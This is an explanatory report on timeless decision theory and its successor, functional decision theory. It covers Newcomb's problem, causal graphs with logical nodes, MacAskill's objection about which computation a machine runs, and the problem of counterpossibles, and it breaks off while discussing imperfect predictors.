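# Timeless decision theory: control over similar decision procedures, and why it stops at dissimilar agents

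## What timeless decision theory says and the terms it uses

Timeless decision theory (TDT) is a theory of rational choice that Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out in 2010. Decision theory is the study of how an agent (a person, or a program that makes choices) should act given what it believes and wants. Most decision theorists hold that an agent chooses a physical act, such as picking up a box. Yudkowsky proposed that an agent should choose as if it determined the result of its reasoning everywhere that same reasoning takes place, whether in its own head, in an exact copy of it, or in a good enough model of it that somebody else is running.

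### Newcomb's problem

Most of the argument over TDT starts from a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) describes roughly this version. A superintelligent being, the Predictor, sets two boxes in front of a player. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). The Predictor has already forecast her choice. If it expected her to take only box B, it put the million in; if it expected her to take both, it left box B empty. It has since left for its next game, and the contents can no longer change. The player has watched the Predictor forecast correctly in a thousand earlier games, which included both one-boxers and two-boxers.

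| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theorists take only box B. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about the world. Taking only box B is better news than taking both, because everyone who took only box B before got a million dollars and everyone who took both got a thousand.

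Causal decision theorists take both boxes. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act with the best expected physical effects, and by the time the player chooses, neither act can affect what is in box B. Yudkowsky suggests imagining that box B has no back, so a friend standing behind it can see inside. Whether the friend sees a million dollars or nothing, the player leaves with $1,000 more if she takes both boxes.

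Causal decision theorists know that they leave with less money. They say this is because the Predictor pays people for being irrational, much as an eccentric might pay people for believing that the sky is green. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, answer that the Predictor responds only to which boxes a player is going to take, not to how she decides, and that anybody can take one box. The dispute is still open. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, counts fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus. Neal sides with CDT and argues that people will see the case for taking both boxes once they picture a predictor that could really exist, one that works from statistical patterns in people's histories.

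### Conditioning and intervening

Evidential and causal agents both maximise expected utility. The utility of an outcome is a number for how much the agent values it (dollars will do here), and the expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The two formulas differ only in which probability does the weighting:

EDT: EU(a) = Σₓ u(x) · p(x | a)

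CDT: EU(a) = Σₓ u(x) · p(x | do(a))

Here a is an act, x ranges over the possible outcomes, and u(x) is the utility of x. p(x | a) is the probability of x for somebody who learns that a has happened, which is what statisticians call conditioning on a. p(x | do(a)) is the probability of x if somebody steps in and makes a happen, which they call intervening on a.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the second notion an exact meaning with causal graphs, diagrams in which each node is a variable and each arrow a direct influence. In an example Yudkowsky borrows, the season influences whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is on, both of these influence whether the sidewalk is wet, and wetness influences whether it is slippery. The probability of a whole situation is the product of the probabilities of each variable given the variables that point to it. Suppose there is a 25% chance that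 it is summer, an 80% chance of no rain in summer, a 30% chance that the sprinkler is on in summer, a 99% chance that the sidewalk is wet when only the sprinkler is on, and an 80% chance that a wet sidewalk is slippery. The probability that all five are true is 0.25 × 0.80 × 0.30 × 0.99 × 0.80, a little under 5%.

Finding the sidewalk wet gives someone some reason to think that it has rained, but emptying a bucket over it does not. To represent emptying the bucket in the graph, we delete every arrow that leads into "wet", set that node to "wet", and recalculate only the nodes downstream. The factor of 0.99 drops out of the product, the season, the rain and the sprinkler keep their probabilities, and only the probability that the sidewalk is slippery changes. Sjölander (2026) describes the same operation with equations in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*. Each variable has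 an equation that gives its value from its causes plus a random term. To intervene on a variable is to delete its equation and replace the variable with a constant in all the other equations.

The sidewalk example also illustrates screening off, in which learning the value of one variable makes two others independent. Knowing the season helps someone predict how slippery the sidewalk is, but not if they already know that it is wet, so wetness screens off season from slipperiness.

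In a causal graph of Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the player's state of mind before the game to the Predictor's forecast, which in turn has an arrow to box B. Another arrow runs from her state of mind to her eventual act. An evidential agent conditions on the act, treating it as evidence about her earlier state of mind and therefore about what is in the box. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate the expected values for a predictor that is right 99% of the time. Taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 plus 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. With these prizes, and equal accuracy for both kinds of player, EDT favors one-boxing whenever the accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

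An agent using causal decision theory evaluates an act by intervening on it, which cuts the arrow from the agent's state of mind to the act. Box B then has the same probability p of being full whether the agent takes one box or two. One-boxing has an expected value of p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more for any p.

The value of p can still lead a causal agent to make a losing bet. Yudkowsky imagines a causal agent who knows that box B was full in 63 of 100 past games and therefore sets p at 63%. If this agent is offered a third button, which takes both boxes and also bets $100, at five to one, that box B is full, it will press the button. It will then lose the $100, because an accurate Predictor leaves box B empty for players who take both boxes. To choose well, the agent has to foresee its own decision and set p close to zero beforehand.

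The $990,000 does not settle things in favour of EDT, because conditioning has its own problem. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent who can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If she learned that she had picked up the $1, she would infer that she had a good reason, perhaps that a stranger nearby was buying $1 bills for $1,000 each. But if she simply took the $1 instead of the $100, she would be $99 poorer. Yudkowsky agrees with the causal theorists that a decision should rest on what would follow from an act, rather than on what the act would be evidence for.

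### Algorithms and computations

TDT keeps the causal graph and the intervention but changes the node on which the agent intervenes. To identify that node, Yudkowsky distinguishes between an algorithm and a computation, a distinction programmers often ignore. An algorithm is a general recipe whose output can vary with its inputs, such as "Multiply by X". Setting X to 987 and the input to 678 gives the computation 678 × 987, which has a single fixed output of 669,186 on every machine that calculates it correctly.

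An agent's decision procedure, the process that takes it from its situation to its choice, is a computation in this sense. "Pick the option with the highest expected utility" is only an algorithm, and two people who both follow it may order different ice creams because one prefers chocolate and the other vanilla. Adding one person's beliefs, tastes and evidence, along with the options on the menu, gives a computation with only one possible answer. TDT rests on the assumption that the same computation always has the same output. This isn't true of algorithms, so two agents who share a general method of thinking don't necessarily make the same decision. Yudkowsky warns that saying "computation" when one means "algorithm" leads to paradoxes.

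### The rule

In the forum post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), Yudkowsky gave the theory in one sentence: "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". The sentence goes on to include every other place where somebody runs or simulates that computation. An agent that follows the rule takes these steps:

1. It draws a causal graph of its situation and adds a logical node, a variable that stands for the unknown output of its own computation. Arrows run from this node to whatever depends on that output.
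2. It takes as given everything it knows about the starting point of the computation, such as its own beliefs and goals. This screens off the outside influences that made it the agent it is.
3. It supposes that the logical node has one of its possible values, leaves everything upstream as it was, and recalculates everything downstream.
4. It works out the expected utility of the world that results, and does the same for each other possible value.
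5. It returns the value with the highest expected utility, and acts on it.

In the notation used above, the formula becomes:

TDT: EU(a) = Σₓ u(x) · p(x | do(this computation outputs a))

In Newcomb's problem, if the Predictor works by reproducing the player's reasoning, both her act and the Predictor's forecast are downstream of the logical node. When she supposes that her computation outputs "one box", she therefore recalculates the forecast as well as her act. With a 99% accurate predictor, she expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking two, so she takes one. An evidential agent calculates the same figures, but unlike that agent, she never treats her act as evidence about anything upstream of it.

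*Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009), Yudkowsky's reply to the philosopher and computer scientist Gary Drescher, explains why an intervention on an agent's output should leave everything upstream of it unchanged. Suppose an agent has two options, worth 6 and 7, and knows that it always picks the more valuable one. If it considers taking the 6 and is free to draw every inference, it can reason that this option must be worth at least 7, because it always picks the best one. This contradicts what it knows, and an agent that reasons this way can conclude anything. An intervention blocks the inference because it sets the output without allowing any conclusions about the reasons that led to it.

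### Determining without changing

One objection to the word "controlling" in the rule is that nobody can control something already fixed. The output of a computation is fixed before anyone works it out, and so are the contents of box B. Yudkowsky agrees that both are fixed, but he argues that this doesn't rule out control, because the objection confuses changing something with determining it.

Something changes when it is one way at one time and a different way later. An egg that is whole at seven o'clock and broken at eight has changed. The output of a computation and the future as a whole never have one value and later another, so they can't change. But the output can still depend on the reasoning that produces it. On this account, an agent determines its decision, and everything that depends on the decision, without changing any of it. In this report, "logical control" refers to that relation.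 A TDT agent has logical control over whatever would be different if its computation had a different output.

The science writer Martin Gardner argued for the opposite intuition with a variant of the puzzle in which box B is transparent and holds a slip of paper with a large number on it. The player gets the million if the number is prime, but she cannot check whether it is. The Predictor chose a prime only if it expected her to take box B alone. Gardner remarked that no act of will can turn a prime number into a composite one. Yudkowsky agrees, and adds that no act of will can change the player's own decision either, since it too has only one value. If having a fixed value ruled out control, she would control neither the box's contents nor her own choices.

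Yudkowsky contrasts our world with one in which an alien author has written history in advance and hidden machines force events back onto the script whatever people decide. Decisions in that scripted world would make no difference to the outcome. In a world that merely follows physical laws, the agent's deliberation is one of the physical processes that produce the outcome.

If only one output is possible, all the other outputs the agent considers are logically impossible. The agent can still consider them coherently because it does not yet know which ones are impossible. Before anyone had proved Fermat's Last Theorem, mathematicians could likewise reason sensibly about what would follow if it were false. An agent that guesses its own decision can still consider the alternatives, as long as further thought might overturn the guess. Yudkowsky does forbid supposing something the agent can already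 see is contradictory, such as the same computation giving different answers in two places.

An agent takes only one of its options, so no observation can directly settle what would have followed from the others. Yudkowsky nevertheless claims an advantage for TDT here. A TDT agent who tries two-boxing once out of curiosity will get the $1,000 she predicted. A causal agent who foresees that he will take both boxes predicts that box B is empty and that taking it alone would get him nothing. If he tries taking it alone once, and the Predictor foresees that too, he finds a million dollars. Yudkowsky fairly states the causal theorist's reply, which is that the proper test is for an outside force, unknown to the Predictor, to push the player's hand onto the one-box button, and then she does get nothing. Both predictions are correct, but they concern different events. The causal theorist's test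 moves the player's hand without changing her reasoning. A person who is deciding is working out where her reasoning will end, which gives some support to placing the intervention on the result of that reasoning. It does not refute anyone who holds that rational choice concerns the act alone.

### From TDT to functional decision theory

Yudkowsky first discussed TDT in public on the forum LessWrong, where *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve* appeared on 20 July 2009, before any full statement of the theory existed. Another member, Wei Dai, saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish the theory soon and sketched an alternative in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which led to what is now called updateless decision theory. Yudkowsky summarized TDT's main ingredients that August and published the long paper in 2010.

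In 2017 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares replaced TDT with functional decision theory (FDT). FDT is based on subjunctive dependence, their term for the link between two things that depend on the output of the same function, whether or not one causes the other. According to the LessWrong wiki's entry on *Timeless Decision Theory*, a successor was needed because a TDT agent updates on what it has seen before it calculates, and so ignores the good its policy would have done if it had seen something else. It loses money as a result in counterfactual mugging, where a predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for a sum if it lands tails. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have paid the agent a much larger sum, but only if the agent would pay up on tails. A TDT agent who sees tails refuses to pay. TDT and FDT give the same answer in Newcomb's problem.

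TDT's main gap, which FDT inherited, is that nobody has a general method for drawing the graph. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has a correct one, and call working out such graphs from observation perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on agents that learn among other agents, makes the same criticism of FDT. It says that the question of what would have happened if a deterministic algorithm had given a different output does not yet have a well-defined mathematical meaning. Yudkowsky defended TDT on this point in 2009 by arguing that causal decision theorists had usually taken their own counterfactuals for granted too. That is a fair reply to a causal theorist, but it leaves uncertain how widely TDT applies. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, which is sympathetic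 to the theory, says it is unclear whether TDT's graphs can represent anything more complicated than one exact algorithm running in two different places.

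## Two calculators working out the same product

The simplest example of one computation running in two places involves no decision. Yudkowsky imagines one calculator in Outer Mongolia and another on Neptune, both set to multiply 678 by 987 and display the answer at five o'clock on Tuesday. They are so far apart that no signal from either could reach the other in time to affect its display. An observer has visited both beforehand, checked them transistor by transistor, and is satisfied that each will multiply correctly. She has not done the multiplication herself, but a trustworthy source has told her that the answer is either 669186 or 669168.

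The observer does not know which number will appear on either screen, but she is sure the same number will appear on both. A graph that contains only physical causes cannot represent this pair of beliefs, so Yudkowsky adds a logical node.

### Why inspecting both machines is not enough

Yudkowsky first describes a similar case with dice, which an ordinary causal graph can handle. Somebody rolls a die, writes the result on two slips of paper, and sends one to Mongolia and one to Neptune in sealed envelopes. At each place a helper rolls another die and adds the result to the number in the envelope. The two sums are correlated. If the sum in Mongolia is 10, the number in the envelope is at least 4, so the sum on Neptune is at least 5. A graph with only a die and a sum at each place would wrongly make the sums independent. Adding a node for the first roll, with an arrow to each sum, corrects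 this.

The number in the envelope screens off one sum from the other, so someone who has read it can learn nothing more about the sum on Neptune from the sum in Mongolia. More generally, knowing all the physical conditions at both places removes any correlation between dice.

With the calculators, the observer already has full knowledge of the physical conditions, and the correlation remains. The two machines may well have a common cause, such as a factory in Taiwan that made them both. But once she has inspected the machines, knowing about the factory adds nothing. A graph containing only the factory, the calculators and their displays therefore implies

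P(M, N | both inspected) = P(M | both inspected) × P(N | both inspected)

where M is the number on the Mongolian screen and N the number on the Neptunian one. She gives each screen a 50% chance of showing 669186, so the formula gives a 25% chance that both will. That is wrong, as she can see by going through the four combinations:

| Mongolia shows | Neptune shows | Physical causes only | What she believes |
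|---|---|---|---|
| 669186 | 669186 | 25% | 50% |
| 669168 | 669168 | 25% | 50% |
| 669186 | 669168 | 25% | 0% |
| 669168 | 669186 | 25% | 0% |

Yudkowsky's remedy is to add a node for the output of 678 × 987, with an arrow to each display. Nobody can observe this node directly, so the observer can learn its value only from a physical process that carries out the computation, such as one of the two calculators, a third calculator, or her own work with pencil and paper. If she works out the product herself beforehand, she will know what both screens are about to show. She will then be uncertain only about accidents, such as a stray particle hitting a circuit, and an accident in the calculator on Neptune gives no information about the one in Mongolia.

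### The bets

Some statisticians would object that 678 × 987 is a fixed number, so it makes no sense to give it a probability. Yudkowsky points out that a die roll written down inside a sealed envelope is fixed too, and that people who have not seen it still give each number a one-in-six chance. His stronger reply is that anyone who has to act on an uncertain sum needs some number to put into the expected utility formula, and that we can find out which number they use by offering them bets. He offers the observer four:

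- For $1, a ticket that pays $10 if Mongolia shows 669186. It is worth $5 to her, so she buys it.
- For $1, a ticket that pays $10 if Neptune shows 669168. This is also worth $5, and she is just as eager to buy it.
- For 10 cents, a ticket that pays $100 if Mongolia shows 669186 and Neptune shows 669168. She refuses, because the screens will agree and the ticket can never pay.
- For $2, a ticket that pays $2.10 if Mongolia shows 669186 or Neptune shows 669168. She buys it, because one of the two must happen, and makes a certain profit of 10 cents.

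If she relied on the graph without the logical node, she would get the last two bets wrong. She would value the third ticket at a quarter of $100 and buy it, even though it is worthless. She would give the fourth a 75% chance of paying, value it at about $1.58, and turn down a certain profit.

The logical node represents the observer's uncertainty about the product, which behaves like uncertainty about a common cause. Yudkowsky denies that the arrows from the node mean that a number physically changes the screens. If the observer could see every logical consequence of her beliefs, she would know the product once she had inspected the machines and would not need the node. Yudkowsky does not say how to choose probabilities for an unfinished calculation, but suggests asking a human mathematician for now.

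### A different product, and a shared colour

Now suppose somebody resets the calculator on Neptune to 543 × 876, and the observer learns that this product is either 475668 or 475686. The machines are still the same model from the same factory and follow the same algorithm, but they carry out different computations. The graph therefore needs two logical nodes, each with an arrow to one screen. If she sees no connection between the two products, each of the four combinations of displays has a probability of 25%. A ticket that pays $100 for one particular combination is now worth $25.

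The observer can also ask what would follow if 678 × 987 equaled 669168. She sets the first logical node to that value and follows its arrows, as a TDT agent does with the output of its own computation. In the original case, an arrow leads to each screen, so both displays change. Here the only arrow leads to the screen in Mongolia, so her beliefs about the display on Neptune stay the same.

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares give a general rule of this kind. They say that an agent who imagines choosing differently should imagine changes in everything that subjunctively depends on the output of her decision procedure, and in nothing else. Leaving out some of these changes is like expecting the two calculators to disagree about 678 × 987, while including too much is like expecting a different answer to 678 × 987 to change 543 × 876 as well.

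Two things can also match when neither is the output of a computation. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a pink calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo that also happens to be pink. If the owner in Paris had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. Someone who has seen many pink calculators might guess that the next one will be pink, but this gives them no control over its colour.

They also describe a scribe who watches the calculator in Paris and writes down whatever it displays. What she writes depends causally on the calculator's output, and also subjunctively, because she would have written something else if the output had been different. They therefore treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. At the other extreme, if humans and aliens on opposite sides of the universe each discovered arithmetic and built calculators, the machines would agree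 on every sum even though neither had influenced the other and no factory had made both. Levinstein and Soares write in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020) that different implementations of one function have the same results for logical rather than causal reasons.

### MacAskill's foreign calculator

All of this assumes there is a fact about which computation a machine is carrying out. The philosopher William MacAskill denies this in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He is arguing against FDT, but his argument applies equally to TDT, which also depends on recognising the same computation in different places.

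MacAskill imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it adds a minus sign where we would expect none and omits it where we would expect one. If we enter 2 + 2, the first shows 4 and the second shows –4. We can describe the foreign calculator in two ways. The minus sign may mean the same there as it does here, in which case the foreign calculator works out the sum and then negates it, so the two calculators run different algorithms. Or people in that country may write positive numbers with the sign and negative numbers without it, in which case the algorithms are the same and only the notation differs.

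In MacAskill's view, nothing physical about the machines settles which description is right, because which algorithm each one runs depends on how somebody chooses to read its inputs and outputs. The same would be true of a predictor who simulates a player in Newcomb's problem. The player should take one box if the simulation is read as running her algorithm, and both if it is read as running a different one. If the choice of reading is arbitrary, the theory gives her no definite advice. MacAskill adds that requiring only a similar algorithm would not help, because similarity depends on the reading too.

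He thinks the best reply would be a convincing account of when two physical processes perform the same computation, and he acknowledges that philosophers have worked on one. But most of their accounts match physical states to the steps of a computation, and there are usually many ways to do the matching, so a single process runs a great many algorithms at once. Part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's decision procedure step for step. If so, when she supposed that her procedure had a different output, she would also have to suppose that the economy was different, even though the economy has nothing to do with her choice of boxes.

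The blogger Bentham's Bulldog renewed the objection in June 2026, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. He pointed out that defenders of FDT cannot determine whether two processes share an algorithm by checking whether they always give the same output, because they want to distinguish a shared algorithm from mere correlation.

### Sameness up to relabelling

A commenter on MacAskill's critique argued that the two calculators are plainly isomorphic, meaning that changing the labels turns one into the other. A player's simulation might answer in French, printing "deux boîtes" where she would say "two boxes". She can still ask what happens if she chooses two boxes and it chooses "deux boîtes". The simulation may also run at a different speed or use more electricity, but those differences matter only if the prize depends on them.

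*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a post from July 2026, turns this reply into a procedure. Two functions f and g count as isomorphic if there is a reversible relabelling φ of inputs and outputs such that, for every input x that it covers,

g(φ(x)) = φ(f(x))

With MacAskill's calculators, φ leaves the inputs alone and reverses the sign of every output. The relabelling may cover only part of what the two processes do. One calculator might have a key that the other lacks, for example, and they could still match on every sum that both can perform. An agent then decides in four steps:

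1. It finds the act that CDT recommends and works out the expected utility.
2. It looks for processes elsewhere in the world that are probably isomorphic to its own decision process.
3. For each of these, it finds the policy that would be best if the other process followed the same policy, relabelled. It allows for the chance that the match is mistaken and that the world will ignore its choice.
4. If the best of these policies beats the CDT act, it adopts that policy. Otherwise it does what CDT recommends.

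The search in the second step relies on methods programmers already use. Two copies of the same code on different machines are easy to match. Two sorting programs may work differently inside and still produce the same output for every list. If the agent cannot see inside a process, it can compare that process with another on many inputs and look for one where their outputs differ. The post's answer to the example of the US economy is that only a match the agent can find and use will affect its decision, and nobody has proposed a usable match between a brain and an economy.

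This is a good reply to the example of the minus sign, but relabelling alone would match too many computations. Each computation has only one output, so we can always relabel it as the output of another. If we agree to read "669186" as "475668", 678 × 987 matches 543 × 876. But anyone can state the rule "reverse the sign" before doing any sums, whereas to write down the rule that matches these two products, somebody has to work out both of them first, and by then the match doesn't help predict either.

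A comment under the post by Bentham's Bulldog proposes that two calculators run the same algorithm, in the relevant sense, if knowing one's output helps you work out the other's. The commenter admits that this test works only when the calculation is hard enough for the shortcut to be noticeable. But an agent needs the test only to find other instances of itself, and it does not know its own output while it is still deliberating.

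The same commenter shows how an agent could apply the test without relying on any observed correlation. Two computer programs play a game in which each must cooperate or defect. The first sits in a red room and is written in the programming language C. Its twin sits in a blue room and is written in a language just like C, except that capital and small letters have exchanged meanings. The first program reasons as follows:

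1. Suppose that my program outputs "cooperate" in my situation. There is then some record of the steps by which it got there.
2. If I exchange "red" and "blue" throughout that record, every step is still valid. My program would therefore also cooperate if it sat in the blue room and its twin in the red one.
3. Translating a program from one of these languages into the other never changes what it does. My twin, which is such a translation, therefore cooperates too.

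The same steps show that if the program defects, its twin defects. The argument works only if the program treats the two colours alike, since otherwise the second step fails. When it works, it proves the match from the code alone, which would be impossible for a coincidence like the two pink calculators.

Abram Demski, a defender of FDT who had commented on a draft of MacAskill's critique, gave a different reply. He thinks we have other reasons to need facts about which computations are taking place. It seems to him, for example, that whether an animal is suffering depends on the computations in its brain, whatever the brain is made of. Someone who denies that such facts exist must also give up this view of the mind. But Demski agrees with MacAskill that a successful account must not tie the agent's choice to the economy, and he regards this requirement as one of the main obstacles to finding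 such an account.

These replies weaken the claim that the choice of reading is arbitrary. An agent who can prove that a simulation will match its decision has good reason to take the match into account, whatever language the simulation prints in. The replies do not define sameness in general, and *Pragmatic FDT* deliberately avoids doing so. It accepts that agents who differ in their ability to find matches will make different decisions in the same situation.

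### Finding the dependence is a problem of logic

Vladimir Nesov, who took part in the early discussions of TDT on LessWrong, argued in *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) that the agent should have to discover these matches for itself. He writes Newcomb's problem as a short computer program that calculates the player's winnings. One routine makes the player's choice and another makes the prediction. They always give the same output, but their code need not look alike. If it differs, an agent that searches the program for copies of its own code will find the choice but miss the prediction, and will conclude that it controls only the choice.

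Nesov's agent works from the code and tries to prove what follows from each of its own possible outputs. In this example, it can prove that the program returns $1,000,000 if the agent takes one box and $1,000 if it takes two. On this approach, working out which processes vary with your own is a problem of logic. A causal graph cannot solve it, because whoever draws the graph must already know which displays, predictions or people to connect to the logical node.

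### Supposing that a product is different

Even an agent with a correct list of matching processes has to suppose something false when it considers an option it will not take. The observer did this when she asked what would follow if 678 × 987 were 669168. Philosophers use the term "counterpossible" for a claim about what would be true if something impossible were true. Writers on decision theory often call it a "logical counterfactual" when the impossible thing is a false statement of mathematics or logic.

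The difficulty is that we can derive any equation from a false one. Suppose that 678 × 987 = 669168. Multiplication shows that the product is also 669186, so these two numbers are equal. Subtracting gives 18 = 0, and dividing by 18 gives 1 = 0. Multiplying both sides by any number then shows that every number equals zero. The calculator on Neptune, working on 543 × 876, could therefore show any number.

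Nesov's agent faces the same danger. In ordinary logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, whether or not B is true. If the agent could prove early on that it will not take two boxes, it could also prove that taking two boxes would win any sum at all. Normally it cannot prove this before it has decided, and one suggestion in the discussion under Nesov's post guarantees that it can't. Under this suggestion, if the agent ever proves that it will not take some action, it takes that action at once. As long as its reasoning is sound, it can then never find such a proof.

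In TDT, intervening on the logical node avoids this explosion, because the observer changes only the two displays and never does the multiplication that would expose the contradiction. This works well if the arrows are right, but it is not always clear where they should go. Suppose the calculator on Neptune is computing 678 × 988, which is 678 more than the first product, or 669864. If 678 × 987 were 669168, would 678 × 988 be 669846, to preserve the difference of 678? Or would it still be 669864, because it is a separate computation? Each answer keeps one truth of arithmetic and gives up another. Someone who *learned* the first product, instead of intervening on it, could just add 678.

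Philosophers often handle ordinary counterfactuals by imagining the closest possible world in which the supposition is true. MacAskill argues that this gives absurd results when the supposition is that a calculation came out differently. *Functional Decision Theory* uses the example 6288 + 1048 = 7336. The laws of nature rest on mathematics, so a world in which this sum had a different answer would either have a radically different mathematics or contain every contradiction. It might have no atoms, and therefore no boxes of money, so an agent would learn nothing from picturing it about which box to take.

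Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. They would like an operator, which they name "true", that takes any statement of logic or mathematics and returns the agent's probabilities for a scenario in which it holds. They do not know how to define it, so they assume a finished graph. They argue that the difficulty is technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians already cope with suppositions like the one about Fermat's Last Theorem, and an agent needs to know only how things like a prediction of its action would change if its own procedure had a different output, rather than have a theory of every impossible supposition.

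To get round the problem, they also consider that an agent might ask what would happen if it used a different decision procedure, which is at least possible. This is like imagining a different calculator in Mongolia, one wired to display 669168. But then the calculator on Neptune still displays what it did before. To preserve the match, we would have to suppose that every machine working out 678 × 987 behaves like the rewired one, which brings back the original difficulty.

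Another way out is for the agent to ask what it should expect to find in the world if it learned, rather than supposed, that its algorithm had a certain output. Bentham's Bulldog argues that this turns FDT into a version of EDT. If people whose algorithm takes one box also tended to carry a certain gene, the agent would treat its choice as good news about its genes, which defenders of FDT want to avoid. Demski's comments lend this some support. He sees real progress in logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved, but says it has so far produced only something closer in spirit to EDT.

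In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Alexander Kocurek also treats the lack of a theory of counterpossibles as one of the main challenges to FDT. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a defence of FDT from the summer of 2026, leaves the problem to people who know the research better. *Pragmatic FDT* claims to need no theory of impossible worlds, but its third step still has the agent suppose that another process would follow whatever policy the agent chose. The post limits how far the agent may take this supposition, and concedes that the method would fail against a predictor who rewarded the agent for choosing its second-best option.

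Demski says the difficulty would seem damning if some other theory could avoid it, but he doubts that any can. He at first argued that CDT faces the same problem because physics is itself mathematics, so supposing a different physical event means supposing a different mathematical fact. Another commenter replied that a physical system can have well-defined causal counterfactuals, because we can change its state at one moment and calculate what follows without supposing any false mathematics. Demski then withdrew the argument.

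He also questions whether causal structure is always the easier kind to learn. A robot that plays many rounds of a game against an exact simulation of itself will see the simulation make the same move it does in every round. It might discover that their choices match long before it discovers that the two run on separate computers. This is plausible for an exact copy, because the robot can observe the match repeatedly. But the robot would not learn from this what to suppose about a computation that is related to its own but different, as 678 × 988 is to 678 × 987.

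## Newcomb's problem: predictors that copy, approximate or merely guess

In Newcomb's problem, the player is like the calculator in Mongolia. Whether the Predictor is like the one on Neptune depends on how it makes its forecasts, which the usual statement of the puzzle leaves out. A TDT agent needs to know the method to draw the graph, but a causal theorist doesn't, because box B is already full or empty whatever the method was.

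### Andy and his simulation

Yudkowsky describes how somebody could build a predictor that never fails. The player is Andy, an "upload": somebody has scanned his brain neuron by neuron and now runs it as a program on a computer. Real neurons are subject to random heat noise. Andy's program uses pseudo-random numbers instead, which a computer can reproduce exactly, so two runs of Andy in identical surroundings always come out the same. The experiment goes as follows:

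1. At seven in the morning, the experimenters copy Andy together with his surroundings.
2. They run the copy and play it a recording, which says that they have already filled box B or left it empty and asks for a choice.
3. They put $1,000,000 in box B if the copy takes only that box, and leave it empty if the copy takes both.
4. At eight, they play the same recording to Andy, and he chooses.

By eight o'clock nothing Andy does can physically affect box B, so the causal theorist's argument for taking both boxes applies in full. But unless the hardware fails, the copy must make the same choice as Andy, just as two working calculators must give the same answer for 678 × 987. Yudkowsky offers this as an answer to philosophers who think Newcomb's problem is logically impossible, since future engineers might be able to run the experiment.

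His graph of the experiment has these arrows:

- Andy at seven → the simulated Andy's choice
- Andy at seven → Andy's choice at eight
- output of Andy's computation → the simulated Andy's choice
- output of Andy's computation → Andy's choice at eight
- the simulated Andy's choice → the contents of box B

An observer who has examined Andy at seven may still not know what he will do, but she knows that he and the simulation will do the same thing. The logical node represents this. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that Andy will take only box B, she must also think there is a 60% chance that the box contains a million dollars.

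Andy can use the same graph for himself. If his computation outputs "one box", the simulation also took one box, so box B is full and he leaves with $1,000,000. If it outputs "both boxes", the simulation also took both, and he leaves with $1,000. As a TDT agent, he takes one box.

Yudkowsky contrasts him with Bob, a causal decision theorist who has watched a thousand games. When Bob sees another player take only box B, he correctly expects it to be full. On his own turn, though, he treats his choice as independent of its causes, expects box B to be empty, and concludes that taking it alone would get him nothing. Yudkowsky objects that Bob makes an exception for himself, abandoning a graph that worked for a thousand games. To evaluate taking one box, Bob also has to imagine two faithful runs of the same computation producing different outputs, which he can see is impossible.

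### Shortcuts that give the same answer

The Predictor does not have to run the whole of Andy to predict his choice, because a fast computation can reproduce the result of a slow one. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the story of the mathematician Gauss, whose schoolteacher told him to add up the numbers from 1 to 100. The numbers form fifty pairs that each add up to 101, so Gauss could answer 5050 without doing the ninety-nine additions.

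To shorten the simulation of Andy, the Predictor can leave out details that make no difference to his choice, such as the colour of the walls. Suppose the real Andy sits in a green room and the simulated Andy in a blue one, and neither knows which colour the real Andy's room is. Andy might still mention the colour in his reasoning without it changing his choice. In the green room he might think that because the room is green he should take one box, and in the blue room he would reason the same way about blue. If he knew that the real room was green, the shortcut would fail, because he could take both boxes there and only one box in a room of any other colour.

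If the Predictor can prove that the parts it leaves out never affect the choice, the shortcut outputs "one box" if and only if Andy's computation does. Two statements that imply each other must have the same probability, so Yudkowsky gives them a single logical node. The graph is the same as for a full simulation, so Andy takes one box for the same reason.

*One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* points out that a predictor with an agent's source code would still be unlikely to know the agent's exact observations, because of random noise. This worry is partly answered by the fact that the Predictor needs only the observations that affect the choice. It remains serious for an agent who is close to undecided. Yudkowsky accepts that a few neurons might tip the balance for some Andys, splitting the simulations 70% to 30%, but he doubts that many people are so evenly balanced about Newcomb's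 problem. He adds that a philosopher who takes the trouble to argue that tiny disturbances would defeat the Predictor probably has strong enough opinions to be easy to predict.

### One error in a thousand games

Now suppose the Predictor has no proof and instead simulates Andy in a million rooms of various colours, none of them green. It finds that 999 in every 1,000 Andys take only box B, so it forecasts with 99.9% confidence that the real Andy will do the same in his green room. Yudkowsky compares this to the Rabin–Miller test for whether a large number is prime. The test can make mistakes, but its result still depends on the number. A number that is not prime passes one round at most a quarter of the time, so it passes five rounds at most once in 1,024.

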